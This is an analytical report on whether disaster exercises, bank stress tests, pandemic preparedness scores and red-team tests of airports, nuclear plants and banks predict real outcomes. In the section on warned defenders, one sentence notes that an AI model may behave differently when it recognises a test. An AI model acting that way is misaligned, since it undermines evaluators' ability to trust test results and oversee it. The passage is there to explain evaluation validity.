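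Reports on real disasters also repeat earlier findings. *An Analysis of After Action Reports From Texas Hurricanes* (2021) examined 16 reports, containing 500 pairs of problems and proposed solutions, on the storms of 2005 and 2017. It compared one statewide agency's reports from the two seasons and found five problems in both: checking volunteers' credentials, handling donations, sharing information, identifying people who needed medical shelters, and finding transport for evacuation. *Analyzing after-action reports from Hurricanes Andrew and Katrina* (Knox, 2013) found that many recommendations made after Andrew struck Florida in 1992 reappeared, sometimes modified, in federal reports on Katrina.

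A problem can recur even after people have acted on it. "Information sharing" covers so much that some part of it will go wrong in any large emergency, and a state could double its fleet of evacuation buses and still run short in a bigger storm. Louisiana's officials in 2005 were not the people who had received Florida's recommendations. A fair count would follow each recommendation separately, record whether anyone carried it out, and then check whether the same fault returned under similar strain. Exercise Alice's 12 actions can't be followed past the first of these steps because the health department never assigned them.

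### Improving a response and forecasting one

An exercise can improve a response and still be wrong as a forecast, as Grierson's war game was. Repairs made after an exercise can also make its rankings wrong as forecasts. For example, one hospital might score 60 out of 100 in an exercise and repair its faults, while another scores 80 and changes nothing. If both then score 80 in a real emergency, the exercise has helped the weaker hospital, but the original scores did not predict how the two would compare.

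Nearly all the studies in these reviews examine whether exercises improve readiness. In Manchester, Skryabina and colleagues asked whether people who had taken part in exercises responded better to the May attack, but not whether the hospitals that did well in Exercise Socrates also did well then. Exercises tend to expose the same general kinds of problem as real mass-casualty events, but this doesn't show that they can predict which hospital will have those problems.

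A score can't predict anything unless it measures something stable. In *Combining performance and outcome indicators can be used in a standardized way*, trained evaluators scored two full-scale air crash exercises with the same set-up, one in 2008 and one in 2010. Command at the scene scored 3 points in one and 15 in the other. The responders may have improved in two years, or a different commander may have been on duty. If the commander was different, the 2008 score would have been a bad guide to an accident in 2010.

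Different measures of readiness can also disagree. During a regional drill in Los Angeles County, researchers assessed six hospitals with a survey of their plans and supplies, a structured scoring form for the drill, and video recordings of teamwork in the command centres. The drill form and the video ranked the hospitals similarly, with a correlation of 0.82. The survey's ranking had a correlation of only 0.15 with the drill form and −0.34 with the video. Six hospitals are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but the hospitals with the best plans and supplies did not reliably perform best in the drill. No real disaster followed that could show which measure was the best guide to readiness.

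## Bank stress tests and pandemic scores compared with outcomes

Hospitals' exercise scores can rarely be checked against outcomes, because few hospitals go on to face the disaster they rehearsed. Banks are easier to check, because supervisors publish projected losses for named banks, and every bank later reports its actual losses. Researchers can also check a pandemic score for countries that was published in October 2019, a few months before Covid-19 reached nearly all of them.

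### From a recession to a capital ratio

A bank supervisor sets an adverse scenario, usually a severe recession, and a baseline scenario based on what economists expect. For each scenario, analysts estimate what share of each type of loan borrowers would fail to repay. Losses reduce the bank's capital, and profits from ordinary business add to it. Capital is mostly shareholders' money and retained profits. Supervisors divide the remaining capital by the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones.

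Suppose a bank has €12 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a capital ratio of 12%. It has lent €100 billion to households and €50 billion to companies. In the adverse scenario, analysts expect it to lose 3% of the household loans and 8% of the company loans, a total of €7 billion. It earns €3 billion before those losses, so its capital falls to €8 billion. Its remaining borrowers have become riskier, which raises its risk-weighted assets to €110 billion. Its capital ratio therefore falls to 8/110, or 7.3%, which is still above the basic international minimum of 4.5%.

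The result depends heavily on the loss rates. If the correct rates were twice as high, the bank would lose €14 billion, and the ratio would fall to 0.9%. Supervisors disagree about who should estimate these rates. In the European Union, banks make the projections with their own models, and supervisors challenge any that look too favourable (Camara, 2025, *Ten years of bank stress tests in Europe and the United States*). In the United States, the Federal Reserve uses its own models.

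### A fair comparison

The projected 7.3% is a prediction conditional on the recession in the test scenario. If a much deeper recession comes and the bank fails, the projected loss rates may still have been right for the milder one. A fair backtest therefore reruns the model with the growth, unemployment and house prices that actually occurred.

Write A for the actual losses, P(S) for the losses projected under the scenario, and P(R) for the losses that the same model gives under the real conditions. Then

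A − P(S) = [A − P(R)] + [P(R) − P(S)]

The first bracket is the model's error, and the second is the effect of the difference between the scenario and what happened. If the bank in the example loses €12 billion instead of the projected €7 billion, and the model gives €11 billion when analysts enter the real recession, then €4 billion of the gap comes from the scenario and €1 billion from the model.

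### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The best-documented failure of a bank-style stress test involved two American companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them. By June 2008 they held or guaranteed $5.2 trillion of home loans. Congress had created a supervisor for them in 1992, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to base their capital requirement on a stress test. OFHEO took almost ten years to develop the test, which calculated whether each company could get through ten years of bad house prices and interest rates without running out of capital.

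The test came into force in the third quarter of 2002. That year Joseph Stiglitz and two other economists wrote, in a series published by Fannie Mae, that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force, although Fannie Mae's corrected accounts later showed that its capital in 2003 was almost exactly the required amount. In September 2008 the government judged both companies insolvent and took control of them through a procedure called conservatorship. The Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

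Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. They ran OFHEO's model with actual house prices and interest rates, so that errors in the scenario could not affect the comparison. Starting from the end of 2007, and again from 2008, the model predicted that about 0.5% of the mortgages would default within two years. The actual rates were about 2.0% and 2.5%.

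OFHEO had estimated the model from mortgages issued between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. In those data, borrowers who put down less than 10% of the price were about four times as likely to default as those who put down more than 40%. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely. When Frame and colleagues re-estimated the equations every quarter, using only data from the previous seven years, the forecast errors after 2006 fell by about half. Adding local unemployment rates and county house prices improved the forecasts further, while credit scores made little difference.

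The other fault was that the scenario was too mild. OFHEO had copied the path of house prices in Texas and neighbouring states between 1984 and 1993, when they fell by 11% from peak to trough. American house prices fell by 18% from late 2006. Prices in OFHEO's scenario also rose by 2% over the first ten quarters, when new mortgages are increasingly likely to default.

Frame and colleagues assessed how much each fault mattered by calculating when projected losses would have exceeded 0.45% of the mortgages, the minimum capital the law already required for guarantees.

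| Default model | Projected loss in the third quarter of 2008, OFHEO's scenario | When it passed 0.45%, OFHEO's scenario | When it passed 0.45%, actual house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | 0.51% | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | 1.7% | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Around the start of 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with extra variables | 3.7% | Near the end of 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

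Correcting either fault alone would have warned the supervisor three quarters earlier. Correcting both and adding the extra variables would have warned it about two years earlier. The old model understated the losses more than the other fault did, since re-estimating it more than tripled the projected losses for the quarter in which the companies failed.

Some of this improvement depends on hindsight. Nobody in 2006 knew how house prices would move, and Frame and colleagues chose the extra variables after the crash. But the quarterly re-estimation needed only data available at the time. Frame and colleagues don't blame OFHEO much for the 11% fall, because a scenario extreme enough to ensure the companies could never fail would have cost more than it was worth. They are more critical of the ten quarters of rising prices.

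Even the improved test would have given little warning before 2006, because it covered only the mortgages already on the companies' books. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Taken literally, the calculations imply that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO in 2002 to leave out future lending because any assumption about it would be speculative.

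### Why OFHEO left the model alone

The law required OFHEO to describe the test in enough detail for anyone with the data to repeat it. The agency published every equation and coefficient in a formal regulation, so any significant change required a new rule. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could use the published test to plan their business, but also to take risks that the equations didn't capture.

The companies were also much more powerful than their supervisor. They spent $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, while OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year. In 2005, after OFHEO had investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, a draft of its budget withheld the money until its director was replaced. OFHEO's officials therefore had little reason to propose a harder test. If they had proposed one in 2006, the companies might have had to cut lending sharply, which could have made the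 housing crash worse.

### The European backtest

A single failure cannot show how accurate stress tests usually are. *Backtesting European Stress Tests* (Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara, 2017) covers the banking industry as a whole. The 2014 test included 123 banks and used a separate scenario for each European Union country. Each bank reported projected loss rates on its household and company loans in up to ten countries, for each of three years, under both baseline and adverse scenarios.

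Philippon and colleagues used the differences between those projections to work out how sensitive each bank's losses were to the economy. They combined growth, inflation and the change in unemployment into one measure, y, and fitted an equation of the form

ln[l / (1 − l)] = α + βθy

where l is the loss rate, α is the bank's usual level of losses, β is the bank's sensitivity to the economy and θ is the country's. The left-hand side keeps the predicted loss rate between 0 and 100%. They then entered the real figures for 2014 and 2015 and compared the predictions with the money that banks set aside for bad loans in those years.

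If the predictions are unbiased, a bank predicted to lose €1 million more than its baseline should on average lose €1 million more. For the two years together, the average was €1.21 million, a difference that chance could explain. It was €1.43 million in 2014 and €0.91 million in 2015. The predictions accounted for 43% of the variation between banks in 2014 and 21% in 2015. Philippon and colleagues conclude that the tests were unbiased on average, though the high 2014 figure suggests that banks had somewhat understated their sensitivity.

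Share prices provided many more observations. When a country published worse economic figures than forecasters expected, the banks whose predicted losses rose most tended to lose the most market value that day. Investors either learned from the stress tests or already held the same view of which banks were exposed.

The method was much less successful with the worst banks, which stress tests are meant to find. Between 2013 and 2015 the median bank set aside the equivalent of 0.52% of its loans, compared with a prediction of 0.49%. The average was 1.15%, compared with a prediction of 0.75%, because a few banks lost far more than predicted. One set aside 25% in a year, while the highest prediction for any bank was 5%. The backtest also left out 32 banks with restructuring plans, which had received state support after the 2008 crisis and followed different rules in the test.

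The adverse scenario did not occur either. Growth in 2014 and 2015 was slightly better than the baseline on average, so the backtest shows the projections were reasonable for small departures from the baseline. In a deep recession, losses could grow faster than the equation allows, as they did for American mortgages.

Philippon and colleagues found no sign that supervisors wrote easier scenarios for countries with weak banks, or that large or state-owned banks produced more optimistic projections. But losses in countries with fragile banking systems tended to exceed the predictions. Relative to the average for all banks, the excess was 0.79% of loans in Italy and 0.31% in Spain. The Italian figure is large compared with average losses of 1.15%. Either the banks in those countries were too optimistic or their national supervisors did not challenge them enough.

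The 2011 tests were less accurate. Losses were much higher than the baseline projections implied, and the banks' reported sensitivities explained only about 7% of the departures from those projections. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed comfortably in July 2011 but needed a government rescue that October. Philippon and colleagues attribute the later improvement to closer checking by the European Central Bank and to new arrangements for rescuing banks, which made it safer for supervisors to publish bad news. The 2011 results were also less detailed, which may account for part of the difference.

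### Silicon Valley Bank

A severe scenario can still miss a bank's main risk if, for example, it assumes that interest rates will fall and they rise instead. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023 after interest rates had risen quickly. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds. When rates rise, older bonds that pay less lose value, and a bond whose payments are on average six years away loses about 6% for each percentage point. By the end of 2022, the bonds that the bank planned to keep until they matured were worth about $15 billion less than its accounts showed, a gap almost as large as its shareholders' equity of about $16 billion. On 9 March, the day before the bank failed, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion.

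Silicon Valley Bank had never taken the Federal Reserve's stress test. Under rules introduced in 2019, the Federal Reserve tested many banks of that size only every two years, and Silicon Valley Bank's first test was due in 2024. An earlier test would probably have missed the danger. Camara compared the scenarios used since 2014 and found that in the adverse American ones, the interest rate on ten-year government bonds was below the baseline. Lower rates are a natural assumption for a recession, when central banks usually cut them, but they would have raised the value of Silicon Valley Bank's bonds.

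European supervisors, by contrast, had always set the average ten-year rate in their adverse scenarios above the baseline, because they wanted to know what would happen if banks had to pay more to borrow. A similar scenario in the United States might have drawn attention to the bank's bond losses. The bank would not necessarily have failed the test, though, since accounting rules allowed it to leave those losses out of its capital as long as it didn't sell the bonds. The test also measured capital over three years, so it couldn't show whether a bank would survive a two-day run by its customers.

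### Changes in 2025 and 2026

European scenarios have become harsher. The largest three-year fall in national income rose from 2.2% in the 2014 test to 7.5% in 2023, and Camara found that the European scenarios for 2025 were again more severe than the American ones. In 2026 the European Central Bank also tried a reverse stress test. It specified the result, a fall of at least three percentage points in a bank's capital ratio, and asked each of 110 banks to describe geopolitical events that could cause it. This can produce scenarios that no supervisor would have written, but a bank may prefer to describe events so unlikely that nobody asks it to prepare for them.

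The Federal Reserve had long kept the details of its models secret, partly to stop banks from arranging their business to suit the models. Banking groups sued over this in December 2024. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models in full and to seek public comment on each year's scenarios and on important changes to the models. Outsiders may find errors that its staff have missed. However, OFHEO's equations were public for years and nobody got them updated, and having to consult before important changes gives a supervisor a reason to make fewer of them. The proposal would be safer with a fixed timetable for re-estimating the models and publishing backtests.

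### A pandemic score with no scenario

The Global Health Security Index scores countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, produced it with the Economist Intelligence Unit and the Johns Hopkins centre that ran Event 201 in the month the index came out. Researchers used public documents to assess 37 indicators, such as laboratory systems, emergency plans and trust in government, and gave each of 195 countries a score from 0 to 100. Countries didn't rehearse a response, and the scores don't depend on a particular scenario.

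The first edition ranked the United States first, just ahead of Britain. Two years later, the United States had recorded over 700,000 Covid-19 deaths, more than any other country (Patel and Sridhar, 2021, *Toward better pandemic preparedness*).

Early statistical studies seemed to confirm that the index had failed. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found a correlation of 0.31 between countries' scores and their reported deaths per million up to July 2020, so countries rated as better prepared tended to report more deaths. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, also judged the index a poor predictor among the mostly wealthy members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

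Those comparisons didn't allow for important differences between countries. A country with good laboratories and death registers scores well on the index and also counts a larger share of its Covid-19 deaths. High scorers tend to be rich countries with many old people, who were far more likely to die if infected. By July 2020 the virus had barely reached some places. A fair test of the index has to adjust for these differences, just as a bank backtest has to adjust for the recession that actually happened.

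The correlation between preparedness scores and death rates could reverse just because it was measured at a different time. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that across the main European Union countries and Britain it was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021, with higher-scoring countries reporting fewer deaths. Boyce (2023), in *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes*, found a similar early pattern among American states using two other scores, but little evidence that better-prepared states had a lasting advantage.

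### Correcting for age and uncounted deaths

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) made the corrections one at a time. A 10% higher preparedness score was associated with a 3% higher rate of reported deaths 300 days after a country's first case. After an adjustment for uncounted deaths, the same difference in score was associated with a 7% lower death rate, and after a further adjustment for age, with a 10% lower rate. The last estimate was barely distinguishable from no effect.

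In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) studied excess deaths in 183 countries during 2020 and 2021. Excess deaths are deaths beyond the number that would normally have occurred, whether or not a doctor diagnosed Covid-19. To allow for age, they calculated how many people would have died in each country if each age group had died of Covid-19 at the same rate as that age group in the United States, then divided the country's excess deaths by that number. A ratio of 2 means a country had twice as many excess deaths as American rates would have produced.

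Adjusting for age changed the correlation between score and excess deaths from 0.11 to −0.39. Among countries with similar incomes, each additional five points was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, so a 20-point advantage would correspond to a difference of about 0.84, compared with a world average ratio of 1.79. Age makes less difference when the countries are more alike. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, compared selected countries and found that adjusting for age hardly changed their ranking.

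The reversal depends on whose death estimates one uses. Ledesma and colleagues used those from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). When they substituted estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*, the relationship disappeared. Many countries don't register most deaths, so all three organisations have to model part of the toll, and the correlation may partly reflect their methods. The Nuclear Threat Initiative also has an interest in the result, and some of its staff took part in the study, as the GHS Index website acknowledges.

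One indicator in the index covers whether countries exercise their response plans. Countries that scored higher on it had slightly fewer deaths after adjustment for income, but the difference could be due to chance. An indicator built from public documents can't show how good the exercises were, so this is weak evidence either way. Government effectiveness was much more strongly correlated with the death ratio (−0.60).

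### Islands and rich countries

In New Zealand, Matt Boyd and his colleagues Baker and Wilson suspected that islands were obscuring the relationship between scores and outcomes, because many small islands have low scores but could keep the virus out by closing their borders. *The Global Health Security Index*, a summary of their December 2025 study, reports on 47 islands and 142 other places. The researchers used the 2019 scores, which the pandemic could not have influenced, and adjusted for income and corruption as well as age.

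For non-island places with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score ten points higher predicted 26.7 fewer deaths per 100,000. On islands, which averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000 against 193 elsewhere, the score made no meaningful difference. Boyd and colleagues also looked for an effect on economic performance, but their model fitted the data poorly.

This is a strong result for the mainland, but it doesn't settle the disagreement over death estimates, because the figures came from the Global Burden of Disease Study, which IHME coordinates. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by using only 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher scores again tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But when Jang and colleagues separated advanced economies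 from emerging ones, the relationship weakened, and in most years it was no longer statistically significant in either group.

Splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a modest effect hard to detect, so the index may still have some predictive value among similar countries. But much of its apparent success probably comes from distinguishing rich, well-governed countries from poorer ones. A health minister who raises the score by publishing a new emergency plan shouldn't expect deaths to fall as much as these correlations imply.

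### What a failure to predict shows

Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) argue in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* that critics have judged pandemic preparedness scores by the wrong standard. The scores are meant to show governments and donors which capacities a country lacks. They consider laboratories and plans necessary but not sufficient for a good response, because leaders also have to use them and the public has to trust those leaders. Governments can hold one another to commitments to build laboratories but not to elect competent leaders. Total deaths are also a crude measure of success, since they leave out who died, when, and what the response cost.

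An independent panel set up by the WHO had reached the opposite conclusion in 2021. It saw the scores' failure to predict outcomes as a reason to rethink how countries measure preparedness, with more attention to how they perform under real stress.

Stoto and colleagues are right that a list of missing capacities can be useful even if the total score predicts nothing. For example, a hospital without oxygen needs it, however good its managers are. But to call a capacity necessary is to predict that countries without it will rarely do well. Many islands did well without high scores, because closed borders made some of the missing capacities less important. Donors with limited money also need to know which gaps cause the most deaths, and they cannot learn that from a score that nobody has compared with outcomes.

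A better backtest would compare each capacity score with performance on the task that capacity is meant to support. For example, it could compare laboratory scores with the number of tests a country could process in the first months. Haider and colleagues tried something similar in 2020, using the time each country took to confirm its first case. They found no correlation with the overall score, but that time also depended on when an infected traveller arrived.

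## Red teams set against working institutions

A red team that attacks a working institution shows what its staff do, whereas readiness indexes score published plans and tabletop exercises record what officials say they would do. An airport screener asked about a suspicious shape on an X-ray will answer from the manual. If a tester carries a dummy bomb through the checkpoint at the end of the screener's long shift, the result also depends on the queue, the equipment and whether the screener was looking at the screen.

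Unannounced tests give even better evidence, because staff will behave as they would in a real attack. But organisers can only test what they can attack safely, so the method suits security better than epidemic response.

Three official programmes give defenders different amounts of warning.

| Target | Who attacks | Who knows beforehand | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airport screening | Government auditors or security staff posing as passengers | The airport's senior security official and local police | The kinds of weakness, but not the failure rates |
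| US nuclear plants | A mock adversary force | The plant's management and the guards who take part | The number of failed exercises each year |
| British and European banks | Hired specialists | A small team inside the bank, and the authorities | Weaknesses common to several banks |

### Covert tests at American airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers and luggage at about 440 American airports. Its own testers and auditors from its parent department's inspector general try to get dummy weapons and simulated bombs past the screeners. They tell the local police and the airport's senior TSA official about the tests, partly for the testers' safety, but the screeners and their supervisors are not supposed to know.

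In 2015 the inspector general's auditors tested checkpoints at eight airports. ABC News reported that they got through in 67 of 70 attempts, or 96%. The official figures are secret, but Inspector General Roth told Congress in *TSA* (2015) that the results were "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across all eight airports. Equipment, procedures and people had all failed, and the auditors found "layers of security simply missing". If the 70 attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate is 88% to 99%. The TSA already knew about the problem because its own tests had produced similar results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*.

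The head of the department ordered a plan of action within 24 hours of seeing the preliminary results, and Roth credited the tests with changes to the agency's leadership, training and operations. But when auditors tested the checkpoints again in 2017, they still found weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures, and the inspector general's office made eight recommendations (DHS OIG, 2017). ABC News put the failure rate that year at around 80%. That would be an improvement, but still very high, and the two rounds of tests may not have been equally difficult.

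Tests of checked luggage cover a longer period. TSA spent $540 million on luggage-screening equipment and $11 million on training between 2009 and the next audit, published in 2014, but that audit found no improvement, according to DHS OIG (2019). DHS OIG's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) again found weaknesses.

One reason is that the agency was slow to act on its own findings. Starting in 2015, its testers submitted nine vulnerabilities to a new process for fixing them. By September 2018 the agency had formally resolved none of them and had taken up to seven months just to decide which office was responsible, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), an audit for Congress.

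In the latest tests, in 2025, auditors found serious weaknesses at checkpoints and questioned whether the screening technology was ready for a new policy of letting passengers keep their shoes on. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the Department of Homeland Security restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership. Secrecy can keep attackers from learning about a weakness, but this restriction also kept the finding from the people who were supposed to fix it. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, told Congress that the agency had implemented all the recommendations. In March 2026, four months after the final report, the inspector general wrote that his office had received no evidence of this.

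### Mock assaults on nuclear plants

American nuclear plants must be able to defeat attackers with a specified level of skill and equipment, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls the design-basis threat. The commission checks this by staging mock assaults at each plant every three years. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes the 2025 exercises. Inspectors first toured the site, studied the guards' positions and ran tabletop drills on a model of the plant. From this, and with advice from serving special forces soldiers, they wrote attack plans aimed at possible weaknesses. A mock adversary force then carried out the plans with simulated weapons, trying to "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor's fuel.

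The inspectors can't surprise the guards. A plant must keep its normal armed force on duty in case of a real attack, so a second force defends against the mock attack and knows it is an exercise. A good result therefore shows that the defence can work when the guards expect trouble.

Inspectors completed 33 exercises in 2025, including some at a nuclear fuel factory. The defence was effective in 30 and ineffective in two. In the remaining exercise, which they called marginal, the attackers reached some of their targets but not a complete set. From 2018 to 2025, the defence was ineffective in eight exercises, with between zero and two a year. Two failures in 33 is a rate of 6%, but with so few exercises the true rate could be as high as 20%.

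In February 2026 the commission's staff proposed to stop calling exercises "effective" or "ineffective". King (2026), in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, argued that the labels had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios, and that pauses and simulated weapons could distort the outcome. King also proposed letting plants write the detailed scenarios, while the commission would still choose the targets and lines of attack and approve the finished scenarios. King acknowledged that their quality could vary and that people might doubt the independence of a test a plant had helped design.

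The commissioners approved both changes in April, according to Safford's *Staff Requirements* (2026). But they rejected the staff's request for two exercises in each inspection, though King had warned that a single exercise might end quickly or test only one narrow line of attack. For now, inspectors will run one exercise at each plant every three years and observe another that the plant runs. After 2028, they are due only to observe one exercise run by the plant. The commission expects its revised security inspections as a whole to take about half the previous resources, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*.

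Dropping the labels makes sense for finding faults, since guards and managers will discuss mistakes more openly when they have no verdict to dispute. It makes less sense for certification. The commissioners told their staff to respond promptly if plants' performance declined significantly, but a decline would be hard to detect even with an official count of failures, which will end when the labels are dropped. With about 18 inspector-run exercises a year, a doubling of the failure rate from 6% to 12% would mean about two failures a year instead of one, and past totals have varied by that much anyway.

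### Authorised attacks on banks

Since 2014 British regulators have had specialists break into the computer systems of important financial firms under a scheme called CBEST. They attack each firm's live systems, imitating the criminals, hostile states or dishonest employees most likely to target it. CBEST is separate from the tests of whether a bank has enough capital to survive a recession.

The European Central Bank's equivalent is TIBER-EU. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out the steps of the test, which has no pass or fail result. One company researches who might attack the bank being tested and how, and testers then use that research to attack the live systems behind the bank's most important services. Only a small control team inside the bank knows about the test, so it also shows whether the staff who defend the systems notice an intruder. The control team manages the risks,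 because the attack could crash those systems or expose customers' data.

European Union law has required many large banks to undergo tests of this kind since January 2025, normally at least every three years. Banks and authorities can use the TIBER-EU framework as a guide to the tests, but the law takes precedence over it (ECB, 2025).

British regulators' combined findings show that testers exploited basic faults in 13 assessments in 2025, including unpatched systems, weak passwords and poor monitoring, according to the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic*. The Bank's *2023 CBEST thematic* had also stressed basic precautions, but different firms take part each year, so the repetition doesn't show that any particular bank failed to fix its faults. The 2025 review counted 469 successful tactics, about 36 per assessment, but not how many the testers tried, so a success rate can't be calculated.

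The firms also rated their own ability to gather and use information about threats, and their average scores exceeded the targets in every category. The attacks don't directly contradict those ratings, because a bank can know a lot about the threats it faces and still have weak passwords. But the self-assessments alone would have given a regulator a much more reassuring picture than the attacks did.

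The Bank of England advises firms to check that each repair works and has reduced the risk, not just that it is complete. It also recommends looking for the causes of recurring faults, such as an incomplete inventory of the firm's systems. In 2024 the regulators introduced a companion scheme, STAR-FS, to bring similar testing to more firms.

### When the defenders have been warned

Airport tests provide unusually good evidence of how a warning affects results, because two groups of TSA testers, one from headquarters and one made up of local airport staff, used the same scenarios. GAO compared their results using about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of fiscal year 2018. At checkpoints, screeners caught the local testers more often in all three six-month periods, by a margin larger than TSA considered acceptable. For checked luggage, where screeners don't meet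 the tester, the difference was within TSA's standard.

The auditors saw how screeners might have known they were being tested. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said colleagues recognised the bag because the testers used the same one every time. Screeners passed every local test the auditors watched, but failed many run by headquarters.

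Warnings may not explain the whole gap, because about 80 local teams built their own dummy devices, and some of those devices may have been easier to spot. The agency was reporting the better local results to the White House budget office as a measure of its performance.

A warning can also spread by accident. In April 2006 auditors had reached the third of 14 airports when a TSA office emailed 388 employees about the tests and described one of the testers. A senior official recalled the message after 14 minutes, but at least 187 people had received it, four of them at airports still to be tested. DHS OIG's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) concluded that the email had compromised the tests. TSA denied this and said that airport police had already told others about the tests. Nobody alerted the auditors, who could have changed their testers or methods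 for the remaining airports.

Testing guards with advance warning is still useful, because if they fail when they are rested and expecting an attack, they will probably do no better on an ordinary night. But a pass is weaker evidence, since they may do worse without the warning. The same applies to an AI model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Organisers can also weaken a test by overruling the red team. The best-known example is Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million war game with about 13,500 participants that combined computer simulation with exercises by real troops. The US Joint Forces Command ran it over three weeks that summer to try out new ways of fighting. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, commanded the red side, an unnamed country in the Persian Gulf.

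The American side, blue, sent a fleet and demanded surrender. Van Riper expected an attack and struck first. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that blue could not intercept them. His missiles and small boats sank 16 ships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier. The controllers then restored the fleet and continued the game.

Van Riper said the controllers then interfered more seriously, telling his forces to leave air defences where blue could destroy them and not to fire on aircraft bringing in troops. When he found that his subordinates were taking instructions from the controllers, he stepped down as commander. He later complained that the command would claim the game had proved its ideas even though red had never been free to challenge them.

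The organisers denied rigging the game. General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked whether it was better for a side killed on the first day to sit idle for the next 13 days or to come back to life and learn more. Thousands of real troops were waiting to practise landings on fixed dates. Defenders of the command also argued that the simulated fleet had been closer to shore than it would have been in a war, because the game had to fit around peacetime shipping and live training. But the command acknowledged in its final report, which became public years later, that controllers had restricted red so much that the ending was scripted and a blue victory assured.

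Restarting the game was reasonable because organisers could record the possible weakness the sinking had exposed, then test whether the troops could get ashore if the fleet survived. If the ships' position was unrealistic, that was a reason to investigate the result further, but not to ignore it.

Restricting red in the second phase is harder to defend if anyone treats blue's victory as evidence for blue's ideas, since a side that is certain to win will win whether its ideas are good or bad. The exercise could still have been good training for the troops.

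Other programmes limit such disputes by setting rules in advance. TSA's headquarters inspectors must decide before testing which results they will exclude, so that nobody can drop inconvenient ones later. The nuclear commission classed exercises distorted by an anomaly as "indeterminate". War-game organisers could announce beforehand when they will restart play, and report the result of each phase separately.

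### From vulnerability to danger

If testers get through a checkpoint 96% of the time, it is tempting to conclude that flying is extremely dangerous. But the Department of Homeland Security separates risk into three parts: how likely an attack is, how likely it is to succeed if someone attempts it, and how much harm it would do. The second part is vulnerability, and it is the only one that a red team measures. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is

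attacks per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds

With a 96% chance of success, there would be about one success a year if attackers tried once a year, and about one a decade if they tried once a decade. The red team's result would be the same in both cases, because its members attack when their employer tells them to.

A long period without attacks doesn't show that a checkpoint works either, because it could also mean that few people tried to get through. The United States has gone 25 years without another attack like that of 11 September 2001. By the rule of three, this puts the rate of such attacks below about 0.12 a year, with 95% confidence. If an attack required only getting past the checkpoint, and attackers got through 96% of the time, that rate would imply fewer than one attempt every eight years. If they got through 5% of the time, there could have been as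 many as 2.4 attempts a year.

Attackers also face defenses beyond the checkpoint. The security technologist Bruce Schneier told Rahmanan (2026), for *An ode to America's most useless federal agency*, that the most important improvements since 2001 were stronger cockpit doors and passengers who know to fight back. These protect better against hijackers than against bombs, so a weak checkpoint matters more for bombings than for hijackings.

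Red teams may also be more capable than the people they imitate. John Pistole, who ran TSA until 2014, called its internal testers "super terrorists" because they knew the procedures so well. That is a fair reason not to assume that an ordinary criminal would succeed as often. It also applies to the nuclear exercises, where the attackers' planners have toured the site. The objection is weaker for the 2015 airport tests, because Roth said the testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training.

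A vulnerability can be dangerous even when attacks are as rare as estimated. Attackers choose their targets and may try more often once they learn that a defence is weak, so the two factors in the equation are not independent. Roth cited two actual attempts, by men who carried bombs onto flights to the United States from foreign airports in 2001 and 2009. Where one success could kill hundreds of people, even a rare attempt may justify an expensive repair.

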